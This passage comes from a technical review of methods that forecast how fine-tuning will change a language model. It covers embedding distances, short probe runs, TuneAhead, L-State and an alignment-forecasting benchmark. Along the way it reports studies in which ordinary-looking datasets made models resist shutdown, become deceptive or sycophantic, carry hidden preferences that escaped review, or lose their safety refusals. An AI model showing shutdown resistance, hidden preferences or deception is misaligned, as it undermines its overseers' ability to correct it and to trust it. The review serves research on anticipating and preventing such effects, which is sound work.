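The distances discussed so far are between the training data and the behaviour at risk. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) instead measured how similar the new training data is to the data originally used to train the model to be safe. They expected similar data to do more damage to safety, because a model that learned safety from a narrow set of examples would overfit to them.

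The researchers started from the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no safety training, and trained copies of it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For each later dataset, they ranked the safety examples by the average cosine similarity between their hidden states and those of the later data. Some copies learned safety from the most similar examples, others from the least similar or a random set, and then all of them trained on the later dataset. Copies trained on the same number of safety examples were almost equally safe before they trained on the later dataset.

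The table shows the harmfulness score, in percent, after the later training. Each cell lists the scores for the most similar, random and least similar safety examples, in that order.

| Later training data | 1,000 safety examples | 5,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions that ask for lists | 78.3 / 77.0 / 76.7 | 74.3 / 72.7 / 71.7 |
| 100 harmful examples | 76.7 / 76.3 / 76.3 | 67.0 / 66.7 / 69.7 |
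| Alpaca (general instructions) | 48.3 / 56.3 / 45.3 | 44.7 / 41.3 / 39.7 |
| SAMSum (dialogue summaries) | 55.0 / 48.7 / 47.7 | 39.0 / 36.7 / 35.7 |

The most similar safety examples did worse than the least similar in seven of eight comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. The study's headline gap of 10.33 points comes from one additional setting, which also mixed safety examples into the later training on Alpaca. For Alpaca with 1,000 examples, the random set did eight points worse than the most similar set, which suggests that noise alone can exceed most of the gaps.

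The number of safety examples mattered much more. Increasing the number of random examples from 1,000 to 5,000 lowered the score by 10.2 points on average, and using all of the roughly 7,700 examples lowered it further for every dataset. A developer who could change the safety data would gain more from adding examples than from choosing dissimilar ones.

The experiment also varies the safety data and holds the later dataset fixed. A developer fine-tuning an existing model must instead choose among several datasets when the safety training is already fixed. Comparing the experiment's four later datasets doesn't show whether similarity is a good basis for that choice, because they also differ in size and harmfulness.

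### Having a language model read the data

A person or a language model can also read a dataset and guess its side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 64 datasets that look ordinary but cause one or more of eight unwanted behaviours. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers each read eight of the datasets and guessed one behaviour from the list for each. In 63% of trials, the guess was a behaviour the dataset caused, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for a frontier language model.

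Random guessing is too weak a baseline for those figures, because about 67% of the datasets made the model trained on them more likely to resist being shut down. Someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. The language model making the predictions usually gave this answer when it missed the behaviour that a dataset was meant to cause. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the language model was right in 57% of trials and the researchers in 21%, with 12.5% expected by chance. The collection favours datasets whose effects are hard to guess, so accuracy on ordinary data could be higher.

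Most of these effects also appeared in other models. Ye and colleagues found the datasets by training a small Qwen model, and 72% of all 6,575 datasets caused the same behaviour in all five of the other models they tried. The share was only 53% among datasets whose effect three language models had all failed to guess. Some datasets did not reproduce their effect when the team retrained the same model, which limits how accurate any forecast can be.

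*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest alternative to a distance measure. Its benchmark tests forecasts of whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given failure, such as deception or flattery. It covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failures. The test questions use the five most capable models and datasets that the forecaster has not seen. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase.

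Language models that read 100 training examples and gave a probability did poorly, with AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting the task into four numbers:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- how consistently the data pushes towards this failure, as rated by a language model that searches the dataset
- the highest such rating for any failure, which reflects how broadly the data pushes towards bad behaviour
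- how often the untrained model already shows the failure

A logistic regression combines them into a probability. It reached an AUC of 0.801 and a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always forecasting 22%. The regression relied almost entirely on the third number, which forecasts general corruption. The match between the data and a particular failure added little.

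In this benchmark, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model or failure. Dymkiewicz and colleagues found the opposite for capabilities, where the target task mattered far more than the source. The benchmark's design probably accounts for some of this, since it includes both harmless datasets and datasets with deliberately flawed answers.

Chen and colleagues could not compare their forecaster with Data2Behavior, because that method needs a model's internal activations and many of their test models are closed. The closest substitute they could run, the untrained model's failure rate, had an AUC of 0.410, worse than guessing.

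Reading the training data can predict an unintended change only if the data contains visible signs of it. Chen and colleagues' harmful datasets contain flawed answers that a careful reader can find. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge their filtered preference datasets, however, it detected none of the hidden preferences, including the one that later made a model choose Reagan 98% of the time.

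## Comparing the distances with short trial runs

In a probe run, the developer fine-tunes the actual model on the source dataset for a small part of the planned run, records how training goes, and predicts the final result from that. Unlike forecasts made from the data alone, a probe run can reflect the training recipe, such as the learning rate.

The simplest signal is the slope of the loss curve. *TuneAhead* fits a straight line to the logarithm of the training loss:

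ln L_t ≈ a + bt

Here L_t is the loss at step t and b is the slope. If the loss decays exponentially and halves over 100 steps, b is ln(0.5)/100, or about −0.007. The slope measures how quickly the model learns the source, not the target, so predicting a target score from it also requires results from earlier full runs. On its own, the slope ranked sources poorly in Vu and colleagues' experiments.

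### Predicting MMLU scores from a 100-step probe

*TuneAhead* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA more than 1,300 times and predicted the resulting MMLU accuracy. The data came from public instruction collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, plus examples that a language model wrote based on them. The paper varied the datasets by keeping between 500 and 25,000 examples, selecting subject areas and corrupting up to 20% of the labels. It also varied the learning rate and batch size, averaged each score over three seeds, and held out 370 runs for testing.

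Their predictor uses 24 features. Fourteen are static features that describe the dataset before training, including its size, text lengths, near-duplicates, embedding outliers and perplexity. The other ten come from a 100-step probe run and include the starting loss, the loss slope, how much the loss fluctuates, and how much it rises when the parameters move slightly in random directions. A tree model predicts a score from these features by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees.

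| Predictor | RMSE in points | Predictions within 3 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the probe's validation loss in a straight line | 7.43 | 32.8 |
| Perplexity | 6.58 | 32.8 |
| Static features only | 3.50 | 49.3 |
| Probe features only | 3.38 | 55.6 |
| Loss slope | 3.33 | 67.5 |
| Small proxy models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8 |
| All 24 features | 1.47 | 95.1 |

These errors look small partly because the scores vary so much. The published figures imply that the test scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, and even perplexity accounted for 85% of their variance. Some runs badly damaged the model. One scored 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and reached 48.7% after the team made the optimizer settings gentler and removed duplicates and outliers. Spotting a ruined run is easier than ranking several sound datasets. An error of 1.47 points is larger than nine of the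 twelve average gains in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' transfer matrix, so it would hide most of the differences between those sources.

Static features alone did slightly worse than the loss slope, but adding them to the probe features cut the RMSE from 3.38 to 1.47. One likely reason is that the probe's 100 steps with a batch size of 16 cover only 1,600 examples, so it can't show how large a dataset is or how much of it repeats. The ten probe features did no better than the loss slope alone, even though they include it, so gaps of about 0.1 points between rows mean little.

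ProxyLM was the strongest competing method. It predicts the large model's score from the scores of much smaller models (135 to 560 million parameters) and, optionally, simple text statistics. Its RMSE of 2.11 suggests that a trial run in a small model can be more informative than the first 100 steps in the large one.

Perplexity was among the weakest predictors here, although Harada and colleagues found it better than similarity between training data and benchmarks. But their similarity measure, BERTScore, was a weak baseline. It matches the tokens of two texts by their embeddings, and its correlation with the average gains was only 0.112, not significantly different from zero. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) also found perplexity insufficient. It varied the model instead of the data, comparing versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with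 different further pretraining, and its own proxies cut the prediction error by more than half.

### Other targets and other models

*TuneAhead* also tested the same fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA. The full predictor's RMSE was 2.17 points, compared with 2.54 for ProxyLM and 3.45 for the loss slope. On SAMSum, where the score is word overlap with a reference summary, the full predictor's RMSE was only 0.07 points lower than ProxyLM's.

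Errors were much larger on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for which the team had 400 runs. The full predictor's RMSE was 5.02, compared with 6.76 for ProxyLM, 7.33 for the loss slope and 10.01 for perplexity. On Qwen2-0.5B, with 450 runs, the full predictor's RMSE was 3.75 and ProxyLM's was 4.00.

The team trained a new predictor for each model, so the results show that the same kinds of feature are useful in several models, but not that a predictor trained on one model works on another. *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) has a similar limitation. It predicts how many examples a task needs, but the coefficient that converts its score into a number of examples differs between model families.

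The test runs were also sampled at random from all the runs, so variants of Alpaca or Dolly could appear in both the training and the test data. A developer with an unrelated dataset should therefore expect larger errors.

### What the static features leave untested

Twelve of the fourteen static features describe the dataset by itself, including its internal variety and how closely its answers resemble its questions. The other two are perplexity, which measures how well the base model predicts the dataset's text, and a comparison of the dataset's word frequencies with those of a reference pretraining corpus. Only the last compares two datasets, and none of the fourteen uses the target.

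For a given run, the predictor therefore receives the same 24 numbers whether it forecasts MMLU or TruthfulQA. The target affects the forecast only through the past scores used to train the predictor. To forecast scores on a new target, a developer would first have to test many existing fine-tuned models on it.

One probe feature, the drop in the model's score on a fixed, unrelated task during the 100 steps, comes close to measuring interference directly. The study doesn't report how much this feature adds. A developer could apply the same idea to any target by testing the model before and after a probe run.

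*TuneAhead* therefore leaves open whether a source-target distance would improve a forecast that already uses a probe run. Adding static features of the data to the probe improved the forecast, but size and repetition might account for all of the improvement. A direct test would compute distances from each dataset to several targets, add them to the 24 features, and measure the error on source collections and targets that were not used to train the predictor.

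### How long a probe run needs to be

In the *TuneAhead* experiments, adding a 100-step probe raised the share of predictions within two points from 32.8% to 82.5%. Extending the probe to 200 steps raised the share only to 82.8%, while the average probe time rose from 7.76 to 12.11 minutes.

This won't hold for every task. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the squared prediction error into a floor that no probe can remove and a part that shrinks with the number of probe steps c:

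error ≈ floor + K/c^α

K sets the size of the reducible part and α sets how quickly it shrinks. If α is 1, doubling the length of the probe halves the reducible part. If α is 0.25, doubling it removes only about 16%. When each step has a price p, in the same units as the squared error, the best probe length is

c* = (αK/p)^(1/(α + 1))

With K = 100 and p = 0.01, the best length is 100 steps for α = 1 and about 520 steps for α = 0.25.

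Luo and colleagues place the sentiment task SST-2 among those where static features are nearly enough and a probe adds little. On GSM8K, the loss can stay flat for a long time, so a short probe gives unstable forecasts. When labels are very noisy, the floor is high and a longer probe doesn't help.

To support this, they ran 1,500 seeds for each task and probe length and measured how much the outcomes varied. They used that variation as a stand-in for prediction error, so the experiments show how quickly training outcomes settle, not how accurate any particular predictor is. A developer would also need many repeated runs to estimate α for a new task, and the team intends the formula to be used for calibration in advance.

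### Predicting how an unseen model will respond

*TuneAhead* predicts how a new dataset will affect a model that has hundreds of past runs. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) addresses the opposite case, in which the model is new but other models have already trained on the datasets. Its method, L-State, puts the new model through four short, standard training episodes and uses the model's responses to predict how it will respond to other training.

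The standard episodes use synthetic tasks, such as rewriting symbols and adding up tables. Each episode starts from the same checkpoint and trains a small LoRA adapter for eight steps on 32 examples. The team then measures the change in loss on held-out examples of maths, code, science, reading and general text. Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, uses the resulting 20 numbers (four episodes by five measurements) to predict the effects of training for eight steps on GSM8K, MBPP (programming), SciQ (science questions) or BoolQ. The forecast is a small transfer matrix with four sources and five targets, whereas *TuneAhead* predicts one target at a time.

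The team fitted the regression on Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 models, then tested it on GLM-4-9B and Granite-3.1-8B. They fixed every prediction before training either model on the four sources. The table gives RMSE in standard deviations of the responses in the three original models, so it isn't comparable with the errors above, which are in points. Regret is the share of the gap between the best and worst sources that a developer loses by following the predictions.

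| Forecast based on | GLM RMSE | Granite RMSE | GLM regret | Granite regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability only | 1.339 | 1.172 | 0.592 | 0.291 |
| Other models' average response at the same stage | 0.939 | 0.692 | 0.410 | 0.212 |
| Standard episodes | 0.712 | 0.544 | 0.451 | 0.215 |
| Standard episodes and current capability | 0.841 | 0.681 | 0.434 | 0.217 |

On Granite, the standard episodes cut the RMSE from 1.172 for current capability to 0.544, but current capability is a weak baseline. Among the three original models, it gave an RMSE of 9.987, while predicting each source's average effect gave 7.895, close to the 7.772 for the standard episodes. On Granite, averaging other models' responses gave 0.692 without any trial run on Granite itself, so the episodes account only for the drop from 0.692 to 0.544.

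The trial runs didn't improve the choice of source either. Choosing by the average response of other models gave the lowest regret on both GLM and Granite, so a source's average effect is a strong baseline for both trial runs and distances.

The training runs whose outcomes L-State predicts are also very short. They last eight steps, less than a tenth of the length of the probe run in *TuneAhead*. When Liu and colleagues varied the length of the episodes on GLM, L-State's reduction in RMSE relative to current capability fell from 45% at four steps to 25% at sixteen. They didn't test whether the forecasts hold for a full fine-tuning run.

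### Why the science forecast for GLM was reversed

A more constrained version of L-State assumes that training on a given source acts like the same mixture of the four standard episodes in every model. It worked best overall on GLM, with an RMSE of 0.624. But it predicted the wrong direction for every clearly measurable effect of training on SciQ, while the unconstrained version got them all right.

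Random variation in GLM's training doesn't explain the reversal. Liu and colleagues repeated the SciQ training four more times from each of 27 checkpoints, and the effect on the science score had the same sign every time. The mixture weights, however, were unstable. When the team left out one original model at a time and refitted the SciQ weights, the cosine similarity between the sets of weights ranged from −0.555 to 0.322.

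If training on SciQ acts like +0.5 times one standard episode in model A and −0.4 times it in model B, the average weight is +0.05, which predicts a small effect in the wrong direction for any new model that behaves like B. A later comparison of all five models supports this explanation, since one shared mixture fitted 80% of the response for code but only 27% for science.

After the failure on GLM, the team chose between the two versions separately for each source, using only the original three models. This gave an RMSE of 0.554 on Granite, slightly worse than using the unconstrained version for every source.

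A dataset distance that ignores the model makes a similar assumption. The GLM result shows that even the predicted direction of an effect can be wrong when that assumption fails.

### What each method costs

The published costs come from different models, dataset sizes and hardware, so the table shows only rough differences.

| Method | Time on one GPU | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding features in *TuneAhead* | 0.2 to 0.4 minutes each | 2,500 to 5,000 examples |
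| Adding the dataset's average hidden state | 7.5 minutes (Qwen3-14B), 11.8 minutes (Gemma 3 12B) | One dataset, including the forecast |
| Optimal transport with GOT-D | A few minutes | Millions of texts |
| Output-layer gradients | 3 hours | 197,000 examples |
| LoRA gradients with LESS | 48 hours | 270,000 examples |
| 100-step probe run | 7.8 minutes | One dataset and training recipe |
| Full LoRA run in *TuneAhead* | About 3 hours | One dataset and training recipe |

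Embedding distances are by far the quickest to compute for a small dataset. The method that adds an average hidden state takes about as long as a probe run, because the model also has to answer the test questions. Wang and colleagues found that this method was still more than ten times faster than fine-tuning Gemma, which took 7,371 seconds.

Gradient distances save little or no compute compared with a probe run. At the rate LESS achieved, scoring 5,000 examples individually would take about 53 minutes, nearly seven times as long as the probe. Comparing whole datasets takes less work because it needs only the average gradient. But computing that average over 1,600 examples takes nearly the same calculations as 100 training steps with a batch size of 16, and the result reflects the model only at its starting point. A developer who is already doing a probe run could store its gradients and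 compare them with the target's for little extra compute.

Optimal transport takes little time once the embeddings exist, although large datasets need sampling or a sliced method.

The probe run took about 4.3% of the time of a full run. *TuneAhead* reports a total overhead below 5%, but its breakdown lists another 4 to 8 minutes for computing the features, which would bring the total to between 7% and 9%. However, a developer can reuse the static features when trying several training recipes on one dataset.

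Training the predictor takes more compute. It requires 1,300 full runs at three GPU-hours each, which is 3,900 GPU-hours, or three times that if each seed was a separate run. The study's main screening test used the predictor to decide which runs to complete, with a pass mark of 55% on MMLU. This saved 58.4% of the compute and kept 94.5% of the runs that would have passed. The saving is about 1.75 GPU-hours per candidate, so it would take about 2,200 candidates to save as much compute as training the predictor used.

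L-State has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Its four standard episodes use 32 training steps, enough to train on each of the study's four candidate sources for eight steps and measure the results instead of forecasting them. The standard episodes save compute only when there are more candidates or the runs are longer.

### When a probe run is impractical

Probe runs make little sense when the full run is short. Harada and colleagues fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples in roughly 30 minutes per run. Their LoRA runs made ten passes through the data with a batch size of 128, about 80 steps in total, fewer than the probe in *TuneAhead* uses. A developer could train on ten such datasets in about five hours.

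Probing every candidate takes a lot of compute when the pool is large. At 7.76 minutes each, probing all 1,553 datasets in Schulte and colleagues' pool would take about 200 GPU-hours. Computing one embedding feature per dataset would take 5 to 10 hours at the rate in the table, so an embedding distance could narrow the pool to a shortlist before any probe runs.

A probe is also impossible if the developer can't train the model, for example because the provider keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning. The developer can't compute gradient distances in that case either, but can still compare the source with the target using a separate sentence encoder.

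Some effects may also appear too late for a short trial run to detect. GSM8K is one example from Luo and colleagues, and misalignment may be another. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found more misalignment in runs with lower training loss, so a model that still looks safe after 100 steps could become unsafe by the end of training.
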